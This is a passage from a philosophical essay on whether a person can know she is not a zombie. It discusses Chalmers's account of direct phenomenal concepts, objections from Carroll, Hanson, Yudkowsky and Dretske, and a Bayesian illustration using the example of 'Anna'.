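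Chappell thought this left a difficulty. The belief that physicalism is false does not seem to require any concept of experience, so a zombie could hold it. Whatever physical causes led the zombie to that belief would also explain why dualists hold it. This tempted him to say that zombies have no beliefs at all, and he compared their speech to leaves blown by the wind into the shape of a message. He later added a correction, after someone pointed out that dualists infer their view from beliefs about their own experience. Those beliefs, which a zombie lacks, could justify the view.

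If zombies have no beliefs, Anna's twin has not really gone through the cogito, and Anna's thinking is enough to show that she is conscious. Peli Grietzer, whose email prompted the post, commented that this amounts to a cogito argument, and Chappell agreed.

But Anna must now know that she is really thinking, and not merely doing what her twin does. The philosopher Ernest Sosa faced a similar problem with dreams. He holds that we only imagine things in dreams, so a dreamer who seems to believe she is awake merely imagines believing it. If so, nobody can falsely believe that they are awake. Someone who wonders whether they are awake can believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgement, and they know in advance that only believing it guarantees they will be right. Sosa concludes that "I am awake" is as secure as the cogito. Soteriou (2017), in *Dreams, agency, and judgement*, objects that this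 argument helps only people who already know, just by reflecting, that Sosa's theory of dreams is correct.

The same objection applies to Chappell, since anyone who accepts the functional view of belief will say that the twin has beliefs. *A Simple Theory of Introspection* takes a middle position, on which zombies can have mental representations but cannot know about them by introspection. The twin might then say "I think" truly without knowing it. Anna cannot tell which of these views is right just by noticing that she is thinking.

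Anna could perhaps notice what her thinking is like. In the comments on *Carroll on Zombies*, Chappell says a thought of his may come with a faint image, something like the sound of spoken words, or just a rough sense of what the thought is about. If Anna finds something like this when she thinks, she has a reason to say she is not a zombie. But this reason comes from experience, and she could have got it more easily by looking at the fire.

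### The good case and the bad case

So the stronger version of the cogito depends on whether Anna knows its first premise, even though her twin would assert it too. Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, borrows two terms from the philosophy of perception. In the *good case*, a person has an experience and judges that they have it. In the *bad case*, a person has no experience but makes the same judgement. Anna is in the good case, and her twin is in the bad case if zombies can make judgements.

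A sceptic who infers Anna's ignorance from her twin's mistake needs a principle like "if you would judge the same in the bad case, you do not know in the good case". A commenter on Chappell's blog relied on this principle when he reasoned that he would sincerely think he was not a zombie whether or not he was one, so he could not tell from his first-person experience which he was.

If we applied the principle generally, we would know very little. *Are Zombies Logically Possible?* uses the example of a universe that began five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. If we lived in such a universe, we would still judge that the world was old. But a theory of knowledge would be a poor one if it denied that we know the world is old merely because such a universe is logically possible.

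Some philosophers explain this by saying that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, or if it could not easily have been false. Macpherson finds such answers unsatisfying when the question is whether one has experiences, because they imply only that we know if certain conditions hold, and we may have no idea whether they do. She imagines being the only person on Earth who is not a zombie. Nearly everyone who introspected and concluded that they were conscious would be wrong, so introspection would not be reliable, but she thinks she would still know that she was conscious. Not everyone will share this intuition, and she admits she has not argued for it.

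### Dreaming and being dead

Chappell answered his reader with two comparisons. If he were dreaming, he might sincerely believe he was awake, but it does not follow that he cannot tell he is awake now. Perhaps dreamers make this mistake because their thinking is too fuzzy for them to notice that it is fuzzy, whereas someone who is awake and thinking clearly can notice that their thinking is clear. Similarly, if Chappell were dead, he would not know it, but that gives him no reason to doubt that he is alive.

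Bernard Williams had made the same point about dreaming in his 1978 book on Descartes, in a passage that Soteriou discusses. The ability to tell whether something is so combines two abilities, that of telling that it is so when it is, and that of telling that it is not so when it isn't. Williams's "vital point" is that a person can have one without the other. He gives three kinds of reason why someone might be unable to tell that they are in a certain condition while they are in it:

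- They do not exist to judge anything, as when they are dead.
- They exist but cannot consciously do anything, as in dreamless sleep.
- They cannot reach any conclusion, or any rational one, as when they are drugged or very drunk.

Williams thinks dreamers are in the same position as people who are drugged or drunk. This doesn't prevent someone who is alive, awake and sober from knowing that they are.

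Macpherson argues that Anna could tell the good case from the bad even if her twin could not tell the bad from the good, because we encounter our own states one at a time and being in a state can change our ability to recognise it. For example, a very drunk person often cannot tell that they are drunk, though a sober person can often tell that they are sober. This asymmetry may seem strange because it doesn't arise when we compare two cups side by side. If you can tell that one of them is the blue one, you can tell that the other isn't.

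*Dreaming and Certainty* (Stone 1984) calls it a fallacy to infer from "I can believe that I am awake when I am asleep" to "I cannot know that I am awake when I am awake". Stone argues that being wide awake is a *self-recognising* state. Someone in such a state can recognise it unless something counts as evidence against it, while someone who wrongly believes they are in it lacks what they would need to detect the mistake. Intelligence is not self-recognising, since philosophy students sometimes make intelligent comments without realising it.

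The comparison with dreaming is a stronger objection to the sceptic's principle than the comparison with death. Dead people do not judge that they are alive, so they are not a counterexample to the principle, which concerns people who would make the same judgement. Dreamers do judge that they are awake, at least on the usual view of dreams. If being awake enables people to know that they are awake, the principle is false. But it could be false in general and still be correct about zombies.

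### The sceptic's answer

The sceptic can say that Anna's twin reasons exactly as well as Anna does, while dreamers and drunks reason badly and so miss what a clear-headed person would notice. In the functional sense the twin exists, acts and reaches rational conclusions, so none of Williams's three explanations fits her. If Anna can tell that she is conscious, this can't be because her mind works better than her twin's.

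*The internal problem of dreaming* raises a further problem for Williams's reply by requiring that we can tell one kind of thing from another only if we can detect a difference between them. It suggests that dreams are less coherent than waking life, and that we can use this difference to tell them apart, at least with hindsight. Hindsight would not help with zombies. If Anna's twin somehow became conscious tomorrow morning, her brain would still hold the same memories as Anna's, so she would seem to remember having enjoyed the fire.

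Anna can only answer that the two cases differ in the experience itself. Chalmers argues that this is a very large difference. Philosophers design sceptical scenarios to keep the person's experiences the same. A brain in a vat has the same experiences as you, which is why you cannot easily rule out being one. You can immediately rule out that you are now experiencing bright yellow and green flashes and a deafening noise. The zombie scenario takes away every experience you have, so Chalmers thinks your experience rules it out in the same way. In his view, any situation that seemed exactly the same to you would be one in which you were conscious.

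He means "seem" in the experiential sense. In the functional sense, everything seems the same to the twin. The choice of sense also affects which comparison fits her best. People worry that they might be dreaming but not that they might be in dreamless sleep. Soteriou explains this by saying that dreaming is like seeming to be awake, whereas nothing seems to be the case to a dreamless sleeper. In the functional sense, the twin resembles a dreamer, because it seems to her that she is conscious. In the experiential sense, she resembles someone in dreamless sleep, and it would be odd for Anna to worry, while watching the fire, that she was in that condition.

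The sceptic can still ask whether Anna has any access to this difference. Macpherson describes the worry as one about evidence being "screened-off". Anna is convinced that she has an experience of light and not just a belief that she has one, but her twin is equally convinced of it. Perhaps each can consult only her beliefs, and those, in the functional sense, are the same. Macpherson rejects this. She holds that when Anna judges that she is having an experience, the experience is literally part of the judgement, whereas the twin makes only a "pseudo-judgment", which the twin cannot tell apart from a real one. If Macpherson is right, Anna's judgement does not screen her off from her experience.

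### A calculation

The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that Anna starts by giving even odds to being conscious and to being a zombie. Nobody has any reason to choose these odds in particular, but they make the sum simple. Let *p* be the probability that she would have a certain piece of evidence if she were conscious, and *q* the probability that she would have it if she were a zombie. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the probability that she is conscious given the evidence is:

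0.5*p* / (0.5*p* + 0.5*q*)

Suppose first that her evidence is the statement "I am conscious", which she has just heard herself make. She might not have said it, so let *p* be 0.9. Her twin does whatever she does, so *q* is also 0.9. The result is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, so the odds are still even. Now suppose her evidence is her experience of the firelight. She might have been looking elsewhere, so let *p* be 0.9 again. A zombie cannot have the experience, so *q* is 0 and the result is 0.45/0.45 = 1.

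| Anna's evidence | Probability if she is conscious | Probability if she is a zombie | Resulting probability that she is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement "I am conscious" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Her experience of the firelight | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

The starting odds hardly matter. If Anna had begun by thinking there was only a 1% chance she was conscious, the statement would have left it at 1%, and the experience would still have raised it to 100%.

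Carroll and Chalmers could both accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about what Anna's evidence is. Carroll's argument assumes that her introspection would give the same result in a zombie, so it can't favour either hypothesis. Chalmers thinks that the experience is her evidence and that the statement only reports it. The calculation can't settle this, because it takes for granted that Anna is certain of whatever she counts as evidence. If she were only 90% sure that she was having any experience, she should be only 90% sure that she was not a zombie.

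### Whether Anna begs the question

A sceptic will object that Anna's argument is circular. Having an experience of firelight is a way of being conscious, so if she cites it as evidence, she has already assumed that she is not a zombie.

Stone considers the same complaint about being awake. A sceptic asks how you know that you are awake, and you answer that you have conclusive evidence, which you could have only if you were awake. Stone says this answer begs the question only if you must know that you are not asleep before you can know that you have the evidence. Anna does not seem to need any such prior knowledge. She starts with the fire looking bright to her, without first establishing that she is conscious, and may never have asked herself whether she was a zombie until she read about them.

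Anna cannot adopt the rest of Stone's account so easily. He thinks that being awake is self-recognising because it consists of qualities of consciousness, which are immediately accessible to anyone who has enough of them. That is reasonable in an argument about dreams, where both sides agree that the dreamer and the waking person are conscious, but it is the point in dispute in an argument about zombies.

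However, the sceptic also assumes that Anna's evidence is only the statement, and that the experience itself is not available to her as evidence. The sceptic might reply that evidence should be neutral, so Anna should use only what she would have in either case. But neutral evidence is what she would need to persuade someone else. Suppose two people testify in the same words that they saw a burglary, but one of them was at home all evening. The jury have only the words, so they cannot tell which witness is honest. The honest witness has more to go on, because she saw the burglary.

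This is roughly how Chalmers answers the objection that his zombie twin would say the same thing. He replies "So what?" and says the objection shows at most that others cannot be certain he is conscious. Stone's waking person likewise admits to the sceptic that he cannot prove he is awake, but asks why that should bother him.

Anna's argument therefore does not beg the question in a way that prevents her from knowing its conclusion, though it will not persuade anyone who doubts its first premise. An outsider can accept only that if Anna has experiences, she has evidence that she is not a zombie. Anna can add that she does have experiences, but her zombie twin will falsely claim to have them too, and an outsider cannot tell which claim is true.

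### The two readings of Carroll's objection

On the sceptical reading of Carroll's objection, you cannot tell whether you are conscious or a zombie. Descartes's own conclusion, "I exist", does not answer this, because it would be true of a zombie too. The version of the cogito that starts from experience answers it if experience itself is evidence, since you then have evidence that no zombie could have. Your zombie twin would say the same things as you, but that does not show that she has the same evidence.

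Someone who denies that experience is evidence will find it hard to maintain only that we cannot know whether we are zombies. Chalmers says that anyone who thinks our immediate evidence leaves this open should conclude that we are zombies, since this gives a much simpler view of the world. Illusionists would accept something close to this conclusion, but Carroll would not.

On the conditional reading, anyone who holds that experience is non-physical and has no effect on matter loses their evidence for that view. The stronger cogito doesn't answer this objection. Suppose that Anna and her zombie twin both do the sum on paper, count an experience of firelight as their evidence, and write down "1". Anna has that evidence and her twin doesn't. But if experience has no effects, Anna's experience of the firelight did nothing to make her write the figure or judge it correct. The honest witness says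 she saw a burglary because she did see one, whereas Anna would have said the fire looked bright to her even if it hadn't looked any way to her at all.

Knowing that one is conscious can even be turned against the dualist. In 1975 the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that if a state could do everything that pain does without feeling like anything, nobody could know that they had feelings. Macpherson adapts his argument to zombies:

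1. If zombies are possible, there could be states that do everything that experiences do but do not feel like anything.
2. If there could be such states, we do not know whether we have experiences.
3. We do know that we have experiences.
4. So zombies are not possible.

The stronger cogito supports the third step, so a dualist who uses it against the sceptic has to reject the second step. Macpherson rejects the second step for zombies that make only pseudo-judgements, because she thinks we can know we are in the good case even though these zombies cannot tell that they are in the bad one. Physicalists can say that the look of the fire helps to cause Anna's judgement that it looks bright, but dualists who think that experience has no effects cannot. These dualists need to explain how an experience can support a belief it did nothing to produce.

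## How a belief about experience can be justified if experience does not cause it

Suppose Anna's toe hurts and she believes it hurts. According to epiphenomenalists, the pain did nothing to produce her belief. This raises the problem of how the belief can be justified, which Chalmers calls the greatest tension in a theory like his own. He tried to resolve it in *The Conscious Mind* and returned to it in a 2003 paper that he meant partly as a replacement for the earlier discussion.

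### The paradox of phenomenal judgement

When Anna looks at a red book, she might judge "That's red", "I'm having a red sensation now" or "Sensations are mysterious". Chalmers is not much troubled if physics alone explains the first judgement, which is about the book, or why she reaches for the book. But the other two judgements are about experience, and we would expect her experience to be part of the reason she makes them, just as the existence of stars is part of the reason people believe in stars.

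He calls this difficulty the *paradox of phenomenal judgement*. It comes from four premises:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. What people judge about their experience, in the functional sense of "judge", follows from the physical facts.
3. Whether they have any experience does not follow from the physical facts.
4. People know that they are conscious.

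Here, "follows" means that an ideal reasoner who knew the physical facts could work out the rest by reflection alone. Given the first two premises, Anna's judgement that she is having a red sensation has a purely physical explanation. Given the third, that explanation does not imply that she is having one. This is hard to reconcile with the fourth premise, because when someone knows something, the fact that it is true usually helps explain why they believe it. For example, if we can explain why people believe in UFOs without supposing that UFOs exist, we have less reason to share the belief.

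Chalmers sketches how a physical explanation of such judgements might go. He describes a machine that can report what it perceives but has no access to the workings of its own sensors. If someone asks how it knows there is a red tricycle in the room, it will probably answer that it just sees the tricycle, because it cannot tell that sensors 78 to 84 are active. If it can reflect, it may begin to wonder why red looks the way it does. We can explain all this without first settling whether the machine has any experience.

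Memory does not have the same problem, even though a neuroscientist could explain why Anna walks back to the café for her umbrella by describing only neurons. The description of the neurons implies that she remembers leaving the umbrella there, so the explanation doesn't make her memory irrelevant. In the same way, explaining that a man wants a girlfriend because he is male and unmarried doesn't make it irrelevant that he is a bachelor. According to the third premise, however, no description of neurons implies in this way that Anna feels anything.

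| Premise | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| Physical events have sufficient physical causes | Dualists who think that experience moves matter |
| Judgements about experience follow from the physical facts | People who think that real judgement requires experience |
| Experience does not follow from the physical facts | Physicalists who think that zombies are inconceivable, such as Carroll |
| People know that they are conscious | Illusionists, if "conscious" means having phenomenal consciousness |

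Rejecting the second premise does not help much, because physics would still explain the sounds people make and the words they type when they discuss consciousness. Chalmers accepts all four premises and tries to show that they are compatible.

He thinks that Russellian monists and physicalists who find zombies conceivable but not possible also face the paradox, although both groups can say that experience has effects. On both views, a complete physical explanation of Anna's judgement would apply equally well to a conceivable zombie, so her experience would still be irrelevant to the explanation.

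These physicalists have a good reply. If Anna's pain is a certain pattern of firing, an explanation of her belief that mentions the firing also mentions the pain, whether or not anyone could discover this by reflection. To know that her toe hurts, Anna may need the pain to have helped cause her belief, but she doesn't need to be able to deduce the pain from a description of her brain. The paradox is therefore most serious for epiphenomenalists, who think the pain did not help cause her belief, however the pain is described. Chalmers grants epiphenomenalism for the sake of argument when he answers the objections.

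### Having an experience as evidence for it

A natural objection to epiphenomenalism relies on a causal theory of knowledge. If Anna believes that John is in the pool, but neither John nor the pool helped to cause her belief, she does not know that he is there. By the same standard, she does not know that her toe hurts unless the pain helped to cause her belief that it does.

An epiphenomenalist could appeal instead to the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produces it. Given the actual laws of nature, people who judge that they are seeing red generally do have a red experience, whereas the same judgements in a zombie are generally false. On this theory, Anna's belief would be justified but her zombie twin's would not. Chalmers rejects this theory as an account of how we know about our experience. If Anna had only a reliable process to go on, she could not rule out that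 it had failed this time, so she could not be certain that she was conscious, and he thinks she is certain. A causal connection would leave her with the same doubt, so he concludes that neither theory fits our knowledge of experience.

Chalmers's answer is that "it is having the experiences that justifies the beliefs." If Anna's red experience changed into a green one, she would lose her main evidence that she was having a red one. A person is *acquainted* with an experience just by having it, and he takes this relation to be more basic than belief. Acquaintance is not knowledge, because people form no beliefs about many of their experiences, such as the hum of a refrigerator while they are reading, and a distracted person can form a false belief about an experience. Chalmers's opponents can also use this distinction. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, separates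 the experience from the person's awareness and knowledge of it as part of a case for illusionism.

Chalmers denies that he invented acquaintance to rescue a theory. He points to the philosopher Charles Siewert, who defended a similar account of how we know our own experiences but had no sympathy for the idea that experience is irrelevant to explaining behaviour. He also answers the complaint that, if Anna's belief is in her brain, its justification must be there too. If property dualism is true, he argues, Anna is more than her brain, so she might have a justification for the belief that her brain lacks.

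This account gives Anna evidence that her twin lacks, but having evidence is not enough to justify a belief. If a detective has a signed confession in a drawer but picks a suspect by tossing a coin, the confession does not justify the choice. Anna's pain can be her reason for her belief only if the two are connected, and the connection can't be causal if experience has no effects. In 1996 Chalmers admitted that he still lacked an account of how an experience justifies a belief.

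### Attending to a patch of red

In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003), Chalmers proposes that when Anna attends to an experience and thinks about what it is like, the experience can become part of the thought.

Suppose that Anna is looking at a patch of red paint on a white wall. She can think of the way it looks to her under several different concepts:

- the kind of experience that red things usually cause in people;
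- the kind of experience that red things usually cause in her;
- "this quality", meaning whatever quality she is now attending to;
- a concept of the quality itself, as the particular way it is, which Chalmers labels R.

Chalmers uses Frank Jackson's story about Mary to show that R differs from the other concepts. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen black and white. In her black-and-white room, she can believe that tomatoes cause the kind of experience that red things usually cause. When she sees a tomato, she learns which kind that is. She learns something even by thinking "this quality is R", just as someone who knew only that they were about to see a friend's favourite shape would learn something by thinking "this shape is a circle".

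R is what he calls a *direct phenomenal concept*. He pictures it as having a slot, which the quality that Anna attends to fills. For an epiphenomenalist, the case of the patch would go like this:

1. Light from the patch affects Anna's eyes and brain. By a law of nature, the activity in her brain produces an experience of red.
2. She attends to how the patch looks.
3. From this one act of attention she forms two concepts, "this quality" and R. The red quality fills the slot in R.
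4. She judges that this quality is R.

The judgement in the last step is a *direct phenomenal belief*. The experience is part of this belief, so the two are connected even if the experience does not cause the belief. Compare a letter that reads "The flower I found looks like this", with a photograph glued underneath. The photograph did not cause the writer to write the words, but without it a reader would not learn from the letter what the flower looked like.

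We can compare Anna with two physical duplicates looking at identical patches. One sees green wherever Anna sees red, and the other is her zombie twin.

| Who judges "this quality is R" | What fills the slot | The resulting belief |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | A red quality | True, and about red |
| The duplicate who sees green | A green quality | True, and about green |
| The zombie twin | Nothing | False, or neither true nor false |

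Chalmers thinks the zombie's concept is most plausibly empty, which would leave nothing in her belief to be true or false. All three brains are in the same state, so if he is right, the physical facts do not determine what people believe about their experiences. By contrast, people on a planet with XYZ in its seas would mean XYZ by "water" only because their surroundings differed physically from ours.

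Chalmers can now answer a version of Shoemaker's argument on which Anna's belief can be no better justified than her twin's, because they have the same belief and formed it in the same way. He denies both claims, since Anna's experience is part of her belief and her twin has no experience. He extends this to the general belief "I am conscious", because he thinks the zombie's concept of experience is probably empty too. He answers the demand for a causal connection by arguing that being part of something is a closer connection than causing it, so it should support knowledge at least as well.

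The theory assumes that zombies are conceivable and that people have experiences in the sense Chalmers intends, so it can't persuade someone who doubts either assumption. But he needs it only to show that if Anna has non-physical experiences that have no effects, she could still know about them.

### How far the belief is immune to error

A direct phenomenal belief cannot be false, because the same act of attention supplies both the quality that the belief is about and the content of the concept R. The belief is still informative, unlike "I am here", which is true wherever Anna is. When she judges that this quality is R, she rules out that the patch looks green to her.

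Chalmers stresses that this covers few beliefs. "I am in pain" and "I am having a red experience" usually apply concepts the person already had, and such beliefs can be false. Someone who expects to be burnt may briefly mistake a cold sensation for a hot one. Anna can also be wrong if she forms R while attending to the left half of the patch and then applies it to the right half, since the two halves may look slightly different. Her beliefs about which experiences she is *not* having aren't guaranteed to be true either.

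His most awkward case is Nancy, who attends to a patch and tries to pick out the exact shade it appears to have. She has not noticed that the patch looks one shade of red on the left and a slightly different shade on the right. Nothing makes "this shade" refer to one rather than the other, so it refers to nothing, and she has not formed a direct phenomenal concept. If she knows Chalmers's theory, though, she may well think she has. People can therefore be mistaken about whether they hold the kind of belief that cannot be wrong.

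He also warns against confusing a guarantee of truth with justification. A true mathematical belief has the same guarantee, even if it began as a lucky guess. On his account, the person's acquaintance with the quality justifies a direct phenomenal belief. The justification can still fail if, for example, the person is so confused that they also accept the opposite.

Chalmers models the justification of beliefs about experience on ordinary inference. Suppose Anna infers from "the shops shut at six" and "it is seven" that the shops have shut. For her conclusion to be justified, it has to fit the content of her premises, her belief in the premises has to cause her belief in the conclusion, and she has to be justified in believing the premises. When she judges that this quality is R, three similar conditions hold: the content of R matches the quality, the experience is part of the belief rather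 than its cause, and she is acquainted with the quality. Philosophers such as Donald Davidson and John McDowell had argued that an experience cannot justify a belief, because we cannot infer anything from an experience that has no conceptual content, and merely causing a belief does not justify it. Chalmers replies that they overlooked the possibility that the experience is part of the belief.

Anna can then conclude "I am conscious" by reasoning that this quality is R, that R is a quality of experience, and that she has it. Chalmers suggests that the cogito could have three stages: "this quality is R", "I have this quality" and "I exist". The second stage assumes that there is an "I" to have the quality, so Lichtenberg could still object to it, and Chalmers does not try to answer him.

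If experiences can become parts of concepts, why can't heights? Chalmers considers an object that is two metres tall but looks one metre tall. If Anna attends to it and forms a concept of a particular height, it will be a concept of one metre, so its content comes from how the object looks and not from how tall it is. He infers that we must have a special relation to our experiences, but not to heights, and calls it "acquaintance". He adds that having an experience may simply consist in being acquainted with it, so there may be no extra relation to explain. Dretske complains that calling the relation "acquaintance" does not explain how it works.

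The 2003 theory improves on the earlier one because, at least for direct phenomenal beliefs, Anna would not have had the same belief without the experience. But her confidence is no more sensitive to the experience than before. Whatever in her brain makes her ready to assert that she sees red, bet on it or write a book about it would still be there if the experience were missing, and she would not notice its absence.

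### Hanson and beliefs without information

The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar complaint in *Once More, With Feeling* (2016), a blog post about Carroll's *The Big Picture*. He argues that we get information about things by interacting with them, which correlates our states with theirs. Feelings that make no physical difference never interact with anything. Hanson concludes that if zombies are conceivable, no part of your brain ever gets information about whether you feel anything now, whether you felt anything yesterday, or which other systems feel. He asks what the point of having beliefs about such a thing could be. *Gettier in Zombie World* (2011) draws a comparison with a fuel gauge stuck at "full", which gives the same reading whether or not the tank has fuel.

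As it stands, this argument proves too much, because two things can be correlated without either affecting the other. A drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm, so the barometer carries information about the storm even though neither causes the other. An epiphenomenalist can say the same about Anna. Activity in her brain causes both the pain and the judgement that she is in pain, so given the laws of nature, the judgement carries information about the pain. Her judgement is unlike the stuck gauge, because in our world her brain would not be in that state without the pain.

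But people trust barometers because they have seen storms follow low readings. To check in the same way that judgements about pain accompany pain, a person would already need some other way of knowing about the pain. So Hanson is right that Anna cannot learn from the correlation alone that she feels anything. She needs to know by acquaintance that she does, and can then infer that her judgements are reliable.

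The comments on *Carroll on Zombies* raise the same issue in terms of brain states. Chappell told a reader that knowing you are not a zombie does not require a brain state that distinguishes you from one. The reader replied that we should be very careful about believing things for which we have no information as evidence. Chappell answered that the reader had no such information for that rule either, and that this is normal for philosophical questions, which tend not to be empirical.

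Chappell's answer works as an objection to the rule in its general form. But "my toe hurts", unlike a philosophical principle, is a claim about what is happening to one person at a particular time, and we normally expect the facts behind such a claim to have affected the person who makes it. An epiphenomenalist has to say that experience is an exception, and Chalmers's theory is an attempt to explain why.

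### Yudkowsky and the lucky philosopher

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Zombies! Zombies?* that if experience has no effects, philosophers who say true things about it do so only by luck. He observes that if you close your eyes and concentrate on your own awareness, you may think the words "I am aware", and you can then say them aloud. When you do, your awareness seems to have affected your lips.

An epiphenomenalist must deny this. Yudkowsky therefore divides Chalmers in two. The "outer Chalmers" is the physical system that produces his inner speech and types his books. It would type the same books in a world without experience, where they would be wrong, so its reasoning is not a good way to find out about experience. In our world the books are right, but only by "a separate and additional miracle". Yudkowsky, who approaches philosophy with AI design in mind, compares the outer Chalmers to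 a component that systematically writes false statements into a program's memory. If the program inspected its own workings and found the component, it would treat it as a bug and repair it. He thinks that physicalism and a dualism like Descartes's, on which the soul moves the body, both require fewer coincidences than epiphenomenalism.

Chappell replied in the comments that there is no miracle, because a law of nature ensures that brains like ours produce experience. The law could have been different, as could the physical constants that make life possible, but that does not mean it easily could have been. He also denied that the outer Chalmers reasons badly, because he thinks a being without experience does not reason at all. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming that knowledge requires a causal connection, which is the point in dispute.

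Chalmers replied that Yudkowsky's arguments are directed at epiphenomenalism. He believes zombies are possible but does not endorse epiphenomenalism, and he denies that the first view commits him to the second. *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* lists three serious options for people who reject physicalism: epiphenomenalism, the view that experience affects matter, and a form of Russellian monism. The correction is fair, but it does not help someone who does hold that experience has no effects.

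The appeal to a law of nature is only a partial answer. It explains why, given the law, Anna's talk of pain is reliably true, but it leaves the close match between the law and her talk a coincidence. On the epiphenomenalist view, the brain state that makes her say "it hurts" could have come with the taste of honey instead of pain, and physics would still have made her say "it hurts" and hold her foot. Chalmers's theory removes part of this coincidence, because whatever quality came with the brain state would have become part of the content of her direct belief about it, and that belief would have been true. But she would also have said that the feeling was horrible and that she wanted it to stop, and the theory does not explain why the law makes those statements true.

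### Remembering and speaking

Anna also remembers and describes her experiences, and both seem to depend on her brain alone. If yesterday's pain had no effects, it cannot have caused her memory of it.

Chalmers considers his memory of smelling mothballs in a closet as a child. The experience of the smell did not cause the memory, but the accompanying brain state did. If he believed at the time that he was having the experience, his acquaintance with it justified that belief, and an ordinary causal chain connects that belief with what he believes now. He thinks this is enough for remembering. If someone insists that the thing remembered must cause the memory, he is willing to say that we only "pseudo-remember" our experiences, and he thinks nothing important would be lost.

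The theory of direct phenomenal concepts makes this a little harder. R lasts only as long as the experience that fills its slot, apart from perhaps a few moments of vivid memory. After that, Anna has only what Chalmers calls a standing concept of how the patch looked, which is usually less specific. For her to remain justified, the standing concept must descend from R in some suitable way; matching content is not enough. Chalmers concedes that he has no good account of this descent and doubts that anyone else has. He suggests that the physical states that carry the concepts must be causally connected, but that whatever gives the concepts their content need not play a causal role. He compares words that get their meaning from events in the distant past. Anna's brain, rather than those events, keeps her use of such a word steady from one day to the next.

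Hanson's objection is stronger against Anna's memory of yesterday's pain than against her knowledge of her present pain. She is no longer having yesterday's pain, and it is not part of anything she thinks today, so she has to rely on the laws that connect brains with experiences. A dualist can accept this, because hardly anyone thinks memory gives us certainty. But then the special kind of justification Chalmers describes covers only the present moment, much as Descartes's certainty that he existed did.

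If Anna's experience has no effect on her words, it is unclear how they can refer to it. Chalmers answers that people can refer to things they have had no causal contact with. "The largest star in the universe" refers to a particular star, whether or not any of its light has reached us. In the case of experience, he thinks acquaintance takes the place of causal contact. The phrase "red experience" is easy to explain, since children learn to use it for whatever kind of experience red things cause. According to Chalmers, no public word expresses R itself. Anna could invent one, but other people could understand it only as a name for whatever quality she was having at the time. If he is right, physics has less to explain than it seemed, because Anna cannot put into words the part of her belief that depends on her experience.

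### Views on which experience has effects

One can avoid most of these difficulties by holding that the pain helps to cause Anna's belief.

Dualists who think that experience moves matter can say that it causes our beliefs about experience, but they have to give up causal closure. Elitzur was willing to do so. According to Chalmers, he argued that the mere fact that people talk about consciousness shows that the laws of physics must be incomplete, and he suggested that the second law of thermodynamics might be false. Chalmers thinks that such a theory does little to resolve the paradox, which is about explanation. One could presumably describe everything a soul does to Anna's neurons without mentioning what anything feels like to her, and the description would explain her words just as well. But if Anna's pain causes her to believe that she is in pain, she does not face the epiphenomenalist's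 problem about justification.

Physicalists who find zombies conceivable can keep causal closure, because they count Anna's pain among the physical causes of her belief. They can also adopt Chalmers's account of direct phenomenal concepts, since it doesn't require experience to be non-physical. But they have to accept one of the strong necessities that Chalmers rejects, because reflection alone could never show that the pain is the brain state.

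Russellian monists can also keep closure by giving experience the kind of causal role that Goff compared to that of a laptop's circuits. Their difficulty is explaining what Anna is acquainted with. As Speaks objects in a review, *David Chalmers, The Character of Consciousness*, introspection does not seem to reveal the intrinsic properties of the particles that make us up. When Anna attends to her toe, she notices a throb but nothing she would recognise as the inner nature of an electron.

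A monist could answer that Anna is acquainted with the whole and not its parts, just as someone can see a pink area in a newspaper photograph without seeing the dots of ink. But then acquaintance with a pain can leave out much of what the pain is, and a physicalist can say that it leaves out the neurons.

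## Fred Dretske's question of how you know you are conscious

On Chalmers's account, the pain in Anna's toe justifies her belief that it hurts. Dretske allows that experiences may justify such beliefs, but he asks how having an experience makes a person aware that they are having it. Babies and animals have experiences without knowing that they do. Anna must have learned something that a baby has not, and Dretske asks what she was aware of that could have taught her this.

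### How the question differs from Carroll's

Dretske uses "zombie" to mean any human-like creature that is not conscious of anything, whether or not it is a physical duplicate of someone. His question does not depend on whether such creatures are possible. He asks philosophers who think zombies are impossible whether that impossibility is how they know they are conscious, and he doubts that it is.

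Carroll's objection applies only to people who think that experience is non-physical and has no effect on matter, but Dretske's question applies to physicalists as well. Suppose Anna's pain is a brain state that causes her to believe her toe hurts. That would answer Carroll's objection but not Dretske's question, because something can cause a belief, as a blow on the head can, without making the person aware of anything that supports it.

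### What Anna sees would be there anyway

Dretske begins with ordinary perception. He assumes *direct realism*, the view that people see trees and houses themselves and not mental pictures of them. Watching your son do somersaults in the living room is unlike watching the Olympics on television, where you see the athletes by seeing a screen. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. To find out a fact, Anna has to be aware of something that indicates it.
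2. When she perceives, she is aware of objects and their properties.
3. Those objects would have the same properties if she were not aware of them.
4. So nothing she perceives indicates that she is aware of it.

Suppose Anna opens the fridge and sees a bottle of beer. She knows what beer bottles look like, and this one has the right shape and label, so she learns that there is beer in the fridge. But the shape and label don't indicate that anyone is looking, since they were the same a minute ago, when the door was shut.

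Anna might try closing her eyes. She would know that something had changed, but the newspaper in front of her would be the same, so the change is not in anything she sees. Dretske makes the same point about touch. You can feel the difference between glass and sandpaper, but the difference between feeling glass and not feeling it is not a difference in texture.

Anna also sees the bottle from one side, so she has a point of view, which zombies lack. But she does not see the boundary between what she sees and what she doesn't, so she can't have learned about her point of view by seeing it. Her sense of balance and posture doesn't help either, because it informs her about her body, and zombies have bodies too.

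Other philosophers had noticed that people who look for their own awareness find only its objects. In 1903 G. E. Moore called awareness "diaphanous" for this reason. Byrne (2012), in *Knowing What I See*, quotes Gilbert Ryle's remark that when he spots a hawk he finds the hawk but not his seeing of it. Stoljar, in *Knowledge of Perception*, finds it incredible that nobody is ever aware that they see, and warns against drawing that conclusion. He thinks Dretske's argument needs only a weaker claim, for example that "My son is doing somersaults" is terrible evidence for "I am watching my son do somersaults".

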